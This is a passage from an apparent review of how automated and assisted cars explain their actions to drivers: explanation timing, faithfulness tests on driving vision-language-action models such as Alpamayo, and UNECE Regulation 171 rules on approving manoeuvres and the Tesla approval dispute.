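If a car mentions a closed lane 2 km in advance, the driver may have forgotten about it by the time it matters. The car could give the full explanation early and repeat two or three words when the closure comes into view. Designers would have to test how much drivers forget in a minute of ordinary traffic.

Explaining too often also causes problems. If a car brakes sixty times on a half-hour city trip and explains each time in seven words, it talks for nearly three minutes. Shen and colleagues suggest that annoyed passengers might switch the explanations off completely, though they did not test this. Passengers who did so would also miss any important explanations.

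*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two versions of a simulated driverless car. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, rode as passengers, wearing virtual-reality headsets. One version spoke as soon as anything happened. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, first for the car that always spoke and then for the selective one.

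| Event | What the passenger was doing | What the selective car did | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Stayed silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| Later arrival time | Doing a task on a phone | Spoke 20 s later | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
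| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Spoke 20 s later | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Emergency vehicle | Doing a task on a phone | Spoke immediately | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |

Waiting made the messages less of an interruption without making them significantly less useful. Silence also reduced interruption, but passengers missed the information, especially about the pedestrian. Some wanted to know that the car had detected the pedestrian, even though they could see the pedestrian themselves. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

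Overall trust was almost identical for the two versions, at 4.95 and 4.96. But people who began with more trust in automated vehicles liked the selective car much better than people who began with less did. A new owner might therefore want the car to confirm what it detects at first, and to hear less from it over time.

The researchers tested only one selective response to each event, so they cannot tell how a delayed message about the pedestrian would have compared with silence. They also did not measure how much passengers remembered. A delay that suits a passenger can be dangerous for a driver. A message about a later arrival time can wait 20 seconds, but a level 2 driver, who has to supervise the car, needs to know about a pedestrian at once.

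A car could instead time its explanations by estimating risk. Kim and colleagues found that the probability of danger in traffic could control when explanations appear, which is most useful when passengers feel overwhelmed. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, passengers in Kim's study preferred explanations in risky situations to constant explanations.

Predicting what a particular person wants is harder. Shen and colleagues had five people label 1,103 video clips and trained a program to recognise the moments that needed explaining. Given one moment that needed explaining and one that didn't, the best version would pick the right one about 68% of the time. A camera facing the road may not be enough to make this prediction. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded when passengers on real roads wanted an explanation, and found that the car's movements and the passengers'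 bodily signals were among the best predictors. This would make sense if people mostly wonder what is happening when they feel the car do something unexpected.

### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation can make people distrust a car that is driving well. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives with three kinds of explanation. One was correct, one described the action correctly but gave a wrong reason, and one was wrong about both. The driving was identical and always correct. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the average ratings from this experiment.

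| Explanation | Comfort with relying on the car | Preference for relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 3.65 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 1.60 |

Participants also rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanation was wrong, and errors lowered the ratings more when the possible harm was greater. This reaction is partly reasonable, since a passenger whose car stops for a cyclist but announces a red light may wonder whether it detected the cyclist. However, every participant saw each drive in all three versions, which probably made the mistakes easier to spot than on a real trip.

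People do not always notice such mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tended to believe another kind of AI system's explanations even when they were wrong. A passenger who is reading is unlikely to notice that the car gave the wrong reason for slowing down.

A truthful explanation can also reveal that the car has made a mistake. In the experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, 39 people heard either vague explanations, which hid what the car had misidentified, or specific ones with few or many such errors. People felt more anxious and less safe when the explanations contained more errors. It is unclear whether vague explanations also made people feel less safe, because the paper's abstract reports that they did but its introduction reports no significant effect.

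Whether a passenger should worry depends on the error. If a car mistakes a van for a bus, it will still brake for it, so telling the passenger causes needless anxiety. But a car that mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian may brake hard on an empty road, which gives the passenger a reason to be wary. Making all explanations vague would prevent justified worry as well as needless anxiety.

### Trust that matches the car's ability

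Trust in a car is roughly the belief that it will do what one needs when things could go wrong. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, distinguish this from calibrated trust, which varies with what the system can do. In *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues argue that explanations should aim for calibrated trust, not just more trust. A passenger who trusts a driverless car too much may, for example, expect it to handle weather it wasn't designed for.

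Two drivers who trust a car equally on average can differ greatly in how often they rely on it when it fails. Suppose a car handles 99 out of 100 stationary vehicles but only 60 out of 100 rows of traffic cones. Over 100 encounters of each kind, a driver who relies on the car half the time in both situations will be relying on it during about 20 of its failures. A driver who relies on it for 95 of the vehicles but only 5 of the rows of cones will be relying on it during about 3. Both drivers could get the same score on a questionnaire about overall trust in the car.

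Researchers have to vary how well the car copes to detect this difference, then check whether people's trust changes with it. Most of the experiments described here did not do that. In those by Kaufman and colleagues, Avetisyan and colleagues, and Hamid and colleagues, the car drove equally well whatever explanation it gave. Higher trust ratings in such experiments show that people felt better about the car, but cannot show that they would stop relying on it when they should.

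Shen and colleagues measured trust by asking people which seat they would choose in an imaginary self-driving car. When the car offered explanations, most of those who changed seats said they felt relieved and more relaxed. That may be fine in a driverless taxi, but a driver who relaxes in a level 2 car because its explanations sound sensible is a danger, since the car may explain several ordinary manoeuvres perfectly and then miss the next obstacle.

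So an explanation that lowers trust may have succeeded. In the takeover experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers who received explanations trusted the car less after it had handed over control because of roadworks, while trust did not change among drivers who received none. If those who received explanations had learned that the system could not handle roadworks, they were right to trust it less there. To test this, the researchers would have needed to check whether those drivers watched the road more closely at the next roadworks and relied on the car as before elsewhere.

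## Can a vehicle produce a true explanation in time?

A car's computer can produce a sentence in well under a second, but the sentence may not give the real cause of what the car did. An explanation is faithful if it gives that cause, even if the car is wrong about what is on the road. For example, if a car brakes for a plastic bag that it has classified as a pedestrian, "Braking for pedestrian" is faithful. If the car brakes for a cyclist but gives a red light as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the light is red.

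The methods are easier to compare in a single braking event. The car from the earlier examples is travelling at 100 km/h when a stationary van comes into view 120 m ahead, and the car has to start braking within 2.3 seconds. Suppose its software recognises the van after 0.4 seconds, when it is 109 m away, and brakes immediately.

### Messages written in advance

The simplest method is to store a sentence for each state the system can be in. When the car enters its emergency braking state, the screen shows "Braking for obstacle ahead". The computer only has to look up the sentence, so the words are ready almost as soon as the car brakes.

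The message always matches the state, but it contains little detail. A van, a shadow and a faulty radar could all put the car into the same state and produce the same four words. Such messages also cover only behaviour that the designers considered relevant beforehand, as Schwammberger and Klös (2022) point out in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*. If the car brakes for a reason the designers did not foresee, the driver gets a general message or none.

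### Reading the reason from the planner

If the planner follows explicit rules, a program can take the reason for an action from the rule that applied. Schwammberger and Klös propose doing this with a timed automaton, which describes a system as a set of states, clocks, and moves between states. Each move has a condition, called the guard, and may have an action. The program would give the guard as the reason for the action.

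Their example is a controller for road crossings. A car approaching a crossing broadcasts its priority, which rises the longer the car waits. The car may enter only if it has the highest priority and its path is free. If another car reports a priority at least as high, the controller returns to its initial state, and the explanation is that the other car has priority.

For the van, a guard might be that stopping in time requires braking at more than 3 m/s². At 109 m, it requires v²/(2 × 109), or 3.5 m/s², so the car brakes. The program can turn this into "Braking for stopped van" for the driver and keep the figures for an engineer. It can also calculate that the rule would not yet have applied if the van had been more than 129 m away. This is arithmetic on values the planner already has, so it should take a few hundredths of a second at most. But Schwammberger and Klös have not built such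 a system, and they warn that a model with too much irrelevant detail could be too slow for urgent explanations.

The explanation gives the condition that actually triggered the braking, but errors can still enter when that condition is translated into terms people understand. A guard may only require that a variable b stay below a constant c, and a human expert then has to add that this represents a traffic rule. The explanation also goes no further back than the planner's input. If a neural network mistook a shadow for a van, the guard shows that the input included a van but not why.

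Many newer systems have no such rules to read. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe this as a trade-off. Engineers can trace a mistake through a system with separate modules, but errors in one module carry over into the next. An end-to-end network avoids some of these errors but lacks the separate modules that let engineers trace mistakes.

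### A second model that watches the scene

Another method leaves the driving system unchanged and uses a separate model to describe what is happening. This model receives the camera images, and perhaps the car's speed and braking, and generates a sentence such as "The car is braking because a van has stopped ahead".

Jinkyu Kim and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2018. They trained it on explanations people had written for recordings of other people's driving. The writers could not know what the drivers were thinking, so they could only give plausible reasons, and a model trained on these explanations learns to do the same.

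In the braking event, the second model would probably mention the van because it is the most obvious thing in the picture. It would probably do the same if the car had braked for a false radar signal from a bridge, so its explanation can hide the kind of fault that an explanation ought to reveal.

The same gap can exist inside a single network. The driving model OmniDrive computes its path without using the reasoning text it generates, so Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

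### Driving models that reason in words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and generates both text and a path for the car. Some of these models generate the text first and use it to help generate the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a prominent example. One part of the network encodes the images. A language model then generates a short explanation, such as "slow down because the light ahead is red". Finally, a decoder starts from random values for acceleration and steering and refines them in several steps into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

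NVIDIA timed the model on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, one of its high-end graphics processors. The reasoning was 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the pictures | 3 ms |
| Processing all the input | 17 ms |
| Generating the reasoning | 70 ms |
| Computing the path | 9 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

The same set-up without reasoning took 29 ms. At 100 km/h, the car travels 1.9 m in the extra 70 ms, which is a short distance when it has 2.3 seconds to start braking. NVIDIA also found that reasoning improved the driving. In difficult scenes, a small version of the model with reasoning predicted paths 12% closer to those of human drivers than a version without it.

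Other hardware can be far slower. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the openly released version on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. It took about 4 seconds to produce one path from 16 pictures. The reasoning was 11 to 20 tokens long and took 1 to 2 seconds, at about ten tokens a second. A car that depended on this computer would travel 111 of the 120 m before it had a path.

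The next table compares the four methods for the braking event. The first two rows are estimates. For the reasoning model, the ranges run from NVIDIA's measurements to those of Jeon and colleagues. The figures for the second model assume it generates text as fast as the reasoning model.

| Method | When the words are ready | Delay to the braking | How the words can differ from the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
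| Stored message | As the car brakes | None | Several causes share one message |
| Planner's rule | Within a few hundredths of a second | None | Errors in perception remain hidden |
| Second model | 0.1 to 3.4 s after braking starts | None, if it has its own computer | It may pick out the wrong object |
| Reasoning model | 0.01 to 0.7 s before the path | 0.07 to 2 s | The path may not depend on the words |

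These are the times at which the text exists. The driver still has to read or hear it.

The reasoning model in the table's last entry generates its words before the path, but those words are not the only input to the decoder that computes the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder draws on everything the language model has processed, including the pictures and the car's recent movement. It can therefore take the van's position directly from the pictures without using the sentence about it.

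### How researchers test an explanation

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. Under their strictest definition of a faithful model, images can affect the path only through the stated reasoning. A usable driving model could hardly meet this definition, because one sentence cannot convey a van's exact position. A more reasonable test is whether the driving changes appropriately when the stated cause changes. In one of their examples, a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, so without the tree it should drive straight on.

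Suppose a model generates "Brake for the stopped van" and then brakes. To test whether the text guides the car, researchers can keep the pictures and replace the text with "The road is clear, keep going". If the text does guide the car, it should brake less. Researchers can also erase the van from the pictures and run the model again. This second test has four possible results.

| New text | New path | Likely meaning |
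|---|---|---|
| No van | No braking | The van was probably the cause |
| No van | Braking | Something else caused the braking |
| Van | No braking | The text does not depend on what the cameras show |
| Van | Braking | Neither the text nor the path depended on seeing the van |

The first result does not prove that the path depends on the words, since both may depend separately on the pictures. The second can also mislead. If there is a red light beyond the van, the car would have to brake even without the van, although the van was a real cause of the braking.

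Replacing the text requires a control, because a network may react to any change of wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and calculated:

effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

### Does changing the reasoning change the driving?

Manalu and colleagues compared these effects with how far the path moved when the cameras went blank. The next table gives their results for recordings of real driving. Its last column counts scenes in which the text announced a move left or right and the path ended on that side.

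| Model | Text deleted | Decision in the text rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Removing AutoVLA's text affected the model more than putting a wrong decision in the text, so it seems to need some text but not to depend much on the meaning. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning made almost no difference, but false reasoning could move the end of the path, by about 2 m on average. That might be a complete change of plan if the edit replaced "nudge left" with "nudge right", but it is very little if the edit replaced "stop" with "drive on".

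The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance in the last column, but this result may understate their performance. Manalu and colleagues looked only at which side the path ended on, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right will usually end up to the right.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that each model had given as its reason, in 425 cases. The new text never treated the missing object as still there, so the text did depend on the pictures. But the new path did not always match what the new text described. They give examples of this but do not report how often it happened.

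*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger link between reasoning text and driving in Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning as it drove on an empty road in the CARLA simulator. Text about a car in the way made it cover 20 m less in about 6 seconds, while text about accelerating lengthened its planned path slightly. On another route, the model got stuck in all four trials while its own text described nonexistent obstacles such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. Its original explanations were false about the road but apparently faithful to how it was making decisions.

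The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and gave the model the text "road is clear, accelerate". The model had always stopped when it used its own reasoning.

| Obstacle | Effect of the false text |
|---|---|
| Stopped car filling the lane | None |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the road | Crash in 3 of 4 trials |
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Crash in 4 of 4 trials |

The model seems to rely on its words most when the pictures are least clear, which may explain why the two studies differ. The simulator's pictures were unfamiliar to the model because NVIDIA had trained it on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the words to matter less in real traffic. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory reasoning left the model's path unchanged, but tested this in only one scene.

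Jeon and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they asked Alpamayo for six possible paths, it normally generated separate reasoning for each. Giving all six the same text made the paths look no less varied and hardly changed their accuracy, so the wording of the reasoning cannot have made the paths differ.

The crashes also show a drawback of faithful reasoning. When the words guide the car, an error in them can cause a crash. Separating the words from the car's decisions would prevent such crashes, but the driver would then learn nothing from the words about why the car braked.

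### Words that match the driving

An explanation may be false even when the car does what the text describes. *ORION* (2025), which introduced the driving model of that name, presents examples of such agreement as evidence of "surprising interpretability". Nguyen and colleagues also found that ORION's text usually matched its acceleration and braking, and did so better than Alpamayo's.

They then fed ORION a text that made it plan to travel 0.44 m less over the next 3 seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 m), and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 m), so ORION was not responding to the text's meaning. The text ORION wrote matched its driving because both came from the same pictures.

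Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse. Its text affected its driving, but as it approached a stopped car, the two agreed in as few as 13% of the measurements. This was partly because the vehicle had already slowed to a crawl while the text still described slowing down.

Developers can train a model to make its explanations match its driving. NVIDIA first rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasoning. Another AI model graded the explanations, and their average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Agreement rose to 0.85 when NVIDIA rewarded it as well.

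That reward compares only the manoeuvre, so a model that brakes for a red light but generates "Braking for pedestrian" still gets the full score for agreement. Foutter and colleagues therefore also check whether the text matches the images and whether each step follows from the one before. They say that even a text that passes every check may not have influenced the path.

A model's general understanding of traffic does not show whether its explanations are true either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Models that answered well did not predict better paths. Alpamayo 1.5 got 37% right, below the 46% expected from guessing, although answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong. The study compared models with one another, so it cannot show whether any one model's explanation caused its driving.

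### Approving a manoeuvre for a false reason

A false explanation given after the car has braked can mislead the driver about what happened, but one given in a request for approval can cause a crash, because the driver acts on it.

Suppose a car proposes a lane change, citing slower traffic ahead and a clear gap on the left. The driver has about 3 seconds to respond, sees the slower traffic and presses the button. Seeing that the first reason is true makes the second more believable. If the system was wrong about the gap, the driver has approved the manoeuvre without checking for a vehicle there. Asking only "Change lane?" might have been safer, since the driver would have had to look.

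Fluent text makes this worse because it doesn't show how good the evidence is. A passenger's hesitant "I think it's clear" prompts the driver to check, but a language model can produce an equally confident sentence whether the vehicle's cameras had a good view of the lane or almost none.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations by Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged an explanation reliable if it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third failed, mostly because they described things that were absent or in a different place. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Only 74 of the 150 were therefore both reliable and consistent with the planned path.

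The failures were most common where a car is most likely to need approval.

| Manoeuvre in the explanation | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Following another vehicle | 40 of 52 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 |

Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rates on an ordinary trip would differ. But the pattern makes sense, because recognising a vehicle straight ahead is easier than judging whether a gap in the next lane is large enough.

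A car could check its explanation against its path before showing it. Among the reliable explanations, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning. Yu and colleagues had language models compare the text with the path and the lane markings on a map. This check caught most of the unsafe mismatches but raised many false alarms. It would also have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their explanations, and running another language model takes time.

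### Explaining without delaying the car

A car could save time by preparing explanations for events that are likely to happen soon. Chembu and colleagues call an object dormant if it does not affect the car now but could after a single change within the next half-second, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who might step into the road. The car could prepare a sentence for each dormant object and deliver it only if the object makes the car brake.

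With five such objects and three possible manoeuvres for each, the car needs 15 sentences. At 15 tokens each, generating them takes about 0.4 seconds at the speed NVIDIA measured and 22 seconds at the speed Jeon and colleagues measured. In 22 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 600 m and passes the objects. As with any stored message, the main weakness is that the car may brake for something nobody prepared for. The car must also link each sentence to the object that triggered the braking. If it gives the pedestrian sentence whenever it brakes near a pedestrian, the explanation will sometimes be false.

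A car can also run a slow reasoning model beside a fast driving system, the arrangement that *SWIFT* uses for its traffic forecasts. Jeon and colleagues note that developers often combine the two, and that a delay of several seconds can then be acceptable. In the braking event, the fast system would brake after 0.4 seconds, and even on the slower computer the explanation would be ready shortly before the car stopped.

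The slow model did not make the decision, so it can explain why it would have braked, but not necessarily why the vehicle did. In this respect it is much like the second model that watches the scene. The fast system could pass on which object triggered the braking, but an end-to-end network may not have identified one.

Shortening the reasoning would reduce the delay without a second system. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) agrees that long verbal reasoning is too slow for driving, but warns that a faster model may keep the driving improvements and lose the faithfulness of its explanations. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single token for the planner. Jeon and colleagues argue that, after this compression, the readable text no longer reliably explains the planned path.

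The remaining option is to give the driver a short message at the time and record enough data for a fuller account later. Engineers could then rerun the model on that data with the van erased and see whether it still brakes. They would have hours instead of seconds, and could repeat the test with other objects.

This works only if the recording reproduces the original decision. Alpamayo picks its words partly at random and starts each path from random values, so the same images can produce a different path the next time. The car must also record the random numbers and the exact software version. Saving the model's internal data instead would be impractical, since Jeon and colleagues measured about 454 MB for each decision, or 4.5 GB a second at ten decisions a second. Even a perfect recording comes too late to help a driver who has already approved a lane change because of a false explanation.

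## What do vehicle rules require on timing, information and approval?

In Europe and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The technical requirements come largely from UNECE. They determine when a car may act alone, when it must warn the driver first and when it needs the driver's approval. But they contain few figures for how much time a driver should get to respond, and hardly anything about giving reasons for what the car does.

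The main rule for level 2 systems is UN Regulation 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024. UNECE has amended it several times since. A supplement usually clarifies an existing version, while a new "series of amendments" is a new version that often adds functions. The original version is still a reasonable guide to manoeuvres the driver confirms, but not to those the car starts by itself.

### Who starts a manoeuvre

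In the original version, UNECE divides manoeuvres according to who starts them.

| Kind of manoeuvre | What must happen first | Equivalent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it without a prompt from the system | A direct command |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver acknowledges it | Approval |
| System-initiated | The driver gets enough notice to react | Notice, or a veto if the driver can cancel it in time |

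A manoeuvre in this sense takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Braking within the lane doesn't count, so a system can slow down for a broken-down van without permission. The rules on approval and notice apply only to steering round the van.

If automatic emergency braking has brought the car to a standstill, the assistance system may not drive on until the driver acts. The car brakes first and then waits for the driver, much as Sheridan suggested.

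A system may propose a manoeuvre only if there is a justifiable reason for it, and it must show the request visually. It may not propose a manoeuvre if it has information that doing so would force other road users to brake or swerve unreasonably. The system does not carry out the manoeuvre if the driver doesn't confirm it or is receiving a warning for inattention.

After the driver approves a lane change, the system must recheck the new lane and the reason for the change. It must also predict that it will regain stable control in the new lane, finish the change before the car stops (with some exceptions) and stay within the conditions it can handle.

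The rules for lane changes show how quickly a yes can go out of date. If another car is approaching in the target lane, it must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance that the first car covers in one second. The gap needed when the lane change starts is therefore:

gap = u·t + u²/(2 × 3) + v × 1 s

Here v is the first car's speed, u is how much faster the other car is going, and t is the time before the other car starts to brake. UNECE sets t at 0.4 seconds if the sensors have had the other car fully in view for long enough, and at 1.4 seconds otherwise. If the first car is going 100 km/h and the other 130 km/h, the required gap is 43 m when t is 0.4 seconds and 51 m when t is 1.4 seconds.

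In the earlier example of an outdated answer, the other car was 80 m back when the driver looked and was gaining 8.3 m every second. After about 4.5 seconds it would be closer than 43 m, and the system could no longer act on the driver's approval. For confirmed lane changes, UNECE goes further and says the system should aim not to make the other driver brake at all, unless traffic makes it necessary.

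### "Sufficient time" has no number

UNECE requires systems to give the driver "sufficient time to confirm" a manoeuvre, but does not specify how many seconds. The requirement applies to how the system is "designed", a word UNECE uses where an authority mainly examines the design instead of measuring performance. The manufacturer has to explain its timing to the authority, and two authorities could accept quite different answers.

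There is a case for not setting a legal minimum time. A driver behind a slow lorry can have half a minute to answer, while one approaching a closed lane may have ten seconds, and manufacturers might treat any minimum as the normal value. But without a minimum, a manufacturer could use published research to justify very different times, such as the 2.5 seconds and the 10 to 11 seconds that drivers took to answer in two of the experiments by Walch and colleagues.

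UNECE does give figures for drivers who look away. The next table adds up the longest delays the original version allows above 10 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more intensely, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take control at once |
| 18 s | Started to bring the car to a safe stop |

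At 100 km/h a car travels 139 m in 5 seconds and 500 m in 18. In the main example, with a stationary obstacle 120 m ahead, a driver who looked away just as the obstacle came into view could reach it before the first warning was due. The operator in the Tempe crash looked down for about five seconds, so a warning on this schedule would have come at about the time the operator looked up. Manufacturers may warn sooner, and they must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly glance away. But the schedule mainly guards against long inattention and cannot ensure that a driver is watching when the car prompts them.

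### What the car is doing, but not why

Messages to the driver must be unambiguous and timely, and the most urgent must take priority. The system has to tell the driver about planned and current manoeuvres, failures, limits it is approaching, and anything the driver needs to do. UNECE also wants the messages to help drivers understand what the system is about to do with the steering and speed.

A manufacturer must ensure that a justifiable reason for the lane change exists, but the requirements for messages do not oblige it to tell the driver the reason. An arrow and the words "Change lane?" could be enough, and adding "slower lorry ahead" would be optional. The requirements also do not address whether a stated reason is the real one. An authority might object to a false reason as confusing, but that would stretch a requirement about clarity to cover truth.

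This omission is probably less harmful than it sounds, because a convincing false reason can be worse than none. A duty to give reasons would be useful if authorities could test whether the reasons were true, but the tests researchers have devised for driving models still give conflicting results.

### An argument about five and seven seconds

UNECE has tried before to set a time limit for a driver's decision, in Regulation 79, the older rule on steering equipment. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, records the debate. The rule already allowed a one-step design, in which the driver acts once and the car starts an automatic lane change within five seconds. In January 2019, manufacturers and suppliers proposed a two-step design, in which the driver would have seven seconds to start the lane change with a second deliberate action.

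The Dutch expert objected that the limit in force was only five seconds. The French expert supported the proposal but was willing to compromise on the number, and the German expert asked how the two designs would work together in one car. The working party asked the manufacturers' association to reconsider.

These are upper limits, whereas "sufficient time" is a lower one. They stop the car from changing lanes based on an old look in the mirror, because a car that is 30 km/h faster gains 42 m in five seconds and 58 m in seven. The two limits aren't directly comparable, since drivers in the two-step design act again immediately before the lane change and can look again then, while in the one-step design their last look may be five seconds old when the car moves. Seven seconds therefore seems defensible, if drivers do look the second time and don't simply press the button.

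### From asking to telling

The original Regulation 171 required that drivers be informed of system-initiated manoeuvres at least 3 seconds ahead, where possible. But UNECE had left the main requirements for these manoeuvres blank, so the regulation provided no way to approve them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later supplement removed the references to these manoeuvres to prevent misinterpretation. All 41 countries present voted for it. The 3-second clause is therefore no longer a guide to the current rules.

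The 01 series of amendments to Regulation 171 allows these manoeuvres. Since 26 September 2025, it has been binding on the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises its purpose as allowing systems to initiate manoeuvres, to skip requests to put hands on the wheel, or both. According to a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, the driver doesn't have to confirm a lane change but must be able to reject or override it, and must receive a visual signal, along with a sound or vibration, for at least 3 seconds before the car moves sideways.

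Three seconds' notice gives a driver enough time to object, but not to check much first. A seven-word spoken sentence would take 2.8 seconds. A tone and an icon take about half a second, which leaves 2.5 seconds, the average time people needed to press a button in the overtaking experiment, where they rarely used their mirrors. A slower driver can still steer back after the car starts changing lanes, but another vehicle may be alongside by then. The notice may not delay the lane change, because the original regulation already requires the indicator to flash for 3 seconds beforehand in most cases.

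The definition changed along with the new function. The original text described the driver as the only one in charge of controlling the vehicle. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) removes that wording from the definition and says the system assists by carrying out functions that include planning manoeuvres. The introduction still makes the driver responsible in every case.

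UNECE's 02 series goes further. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, cars could start manoeuvres by themselves under these rules, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, 2026). ETSC's *Briefing* points out that these manoeuvres could include entering roundabouts and crossing junctions, where the system has to deal with pedestrians and other road users.

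The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* show that some governments had doubts. In January 2026, China's representative asked about the frequent amendments and whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the changes replied that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the working party added that the regulation should improve safety and that data from any country would be welcome.

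The reply explains why there are so many amendments but doesn't provide the evidence China asked for. According to UNECE's own proposal for the 01 series, the regulation is based on data from a limited number of vehicles. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but had a more basic worry that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A driver could then have as little to do as in a level 3 car while still having all the duties of a level 2 driver.

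UNECE's voting committee nevertheless adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The 01 series became binding six months after UNECE notified the countries of it. If the same waiting period applies, the 02 series cannot become binding before late December 2026.

In May 2026, the working party sent further supplements for a vote in November. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises one that amends the original version's paragraph on how long a driver has to confirm. Another would let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. China objected that this idea did not fit its road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

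### The dispute over Tesla's system

Tesla's supervised driving system has made these questions a political dispute. The company recently renamed the system from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving. It is a level 2 system but can take over many driving tasks and does not require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026 and applied for EU-wide permission. The EU has an exemption procedure for technology that existing rules do not fully cover. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that the applicant must show at least the level of safety that current requirements provide. Other EU countries may recognise the approval before the EU decides.

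RDW bases its case on more than a year and a half of tests on its track and on public roads. It argues that the system is safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver remains inattentive, the system becomes temporarily unavailable. RDW also points out that BMW and Ford already have European approvals for hands-off systems on motorways.

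RDW concludes that such a system makes roads safer when drivers use it correctly. Its effect on safety therefore depends on how closely drivers still supervise it after months of uneventful driving, which tests of the car cannot determine.

ETSC objects to the approval for this reason, among others. Eye tracking also cannot detect whether a driver's mind is wandering. ETSC also told RDW, in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), that the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series. The difference is probably in towns and on country roads, where the 02 series requires hands on the wheel for system-initiated manoeuvres.

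Keeping hands on the wheel matters because putting them back can take about 2.5 seconds, even for drivers who are watching the road, as Kuehn and colleagues found. A car travelling through a town at 50 km/h covers about 35 m in that time. The driver may also get no request to take over and have to notice the system's mistake unaided.

ETSC also objects to secrecy. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, it argues that the vote amounts to a major policy decision on assisted driving, although the committee meets in private and outsiders have no formal way to comment. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how RDW judged the time drivers have to react.

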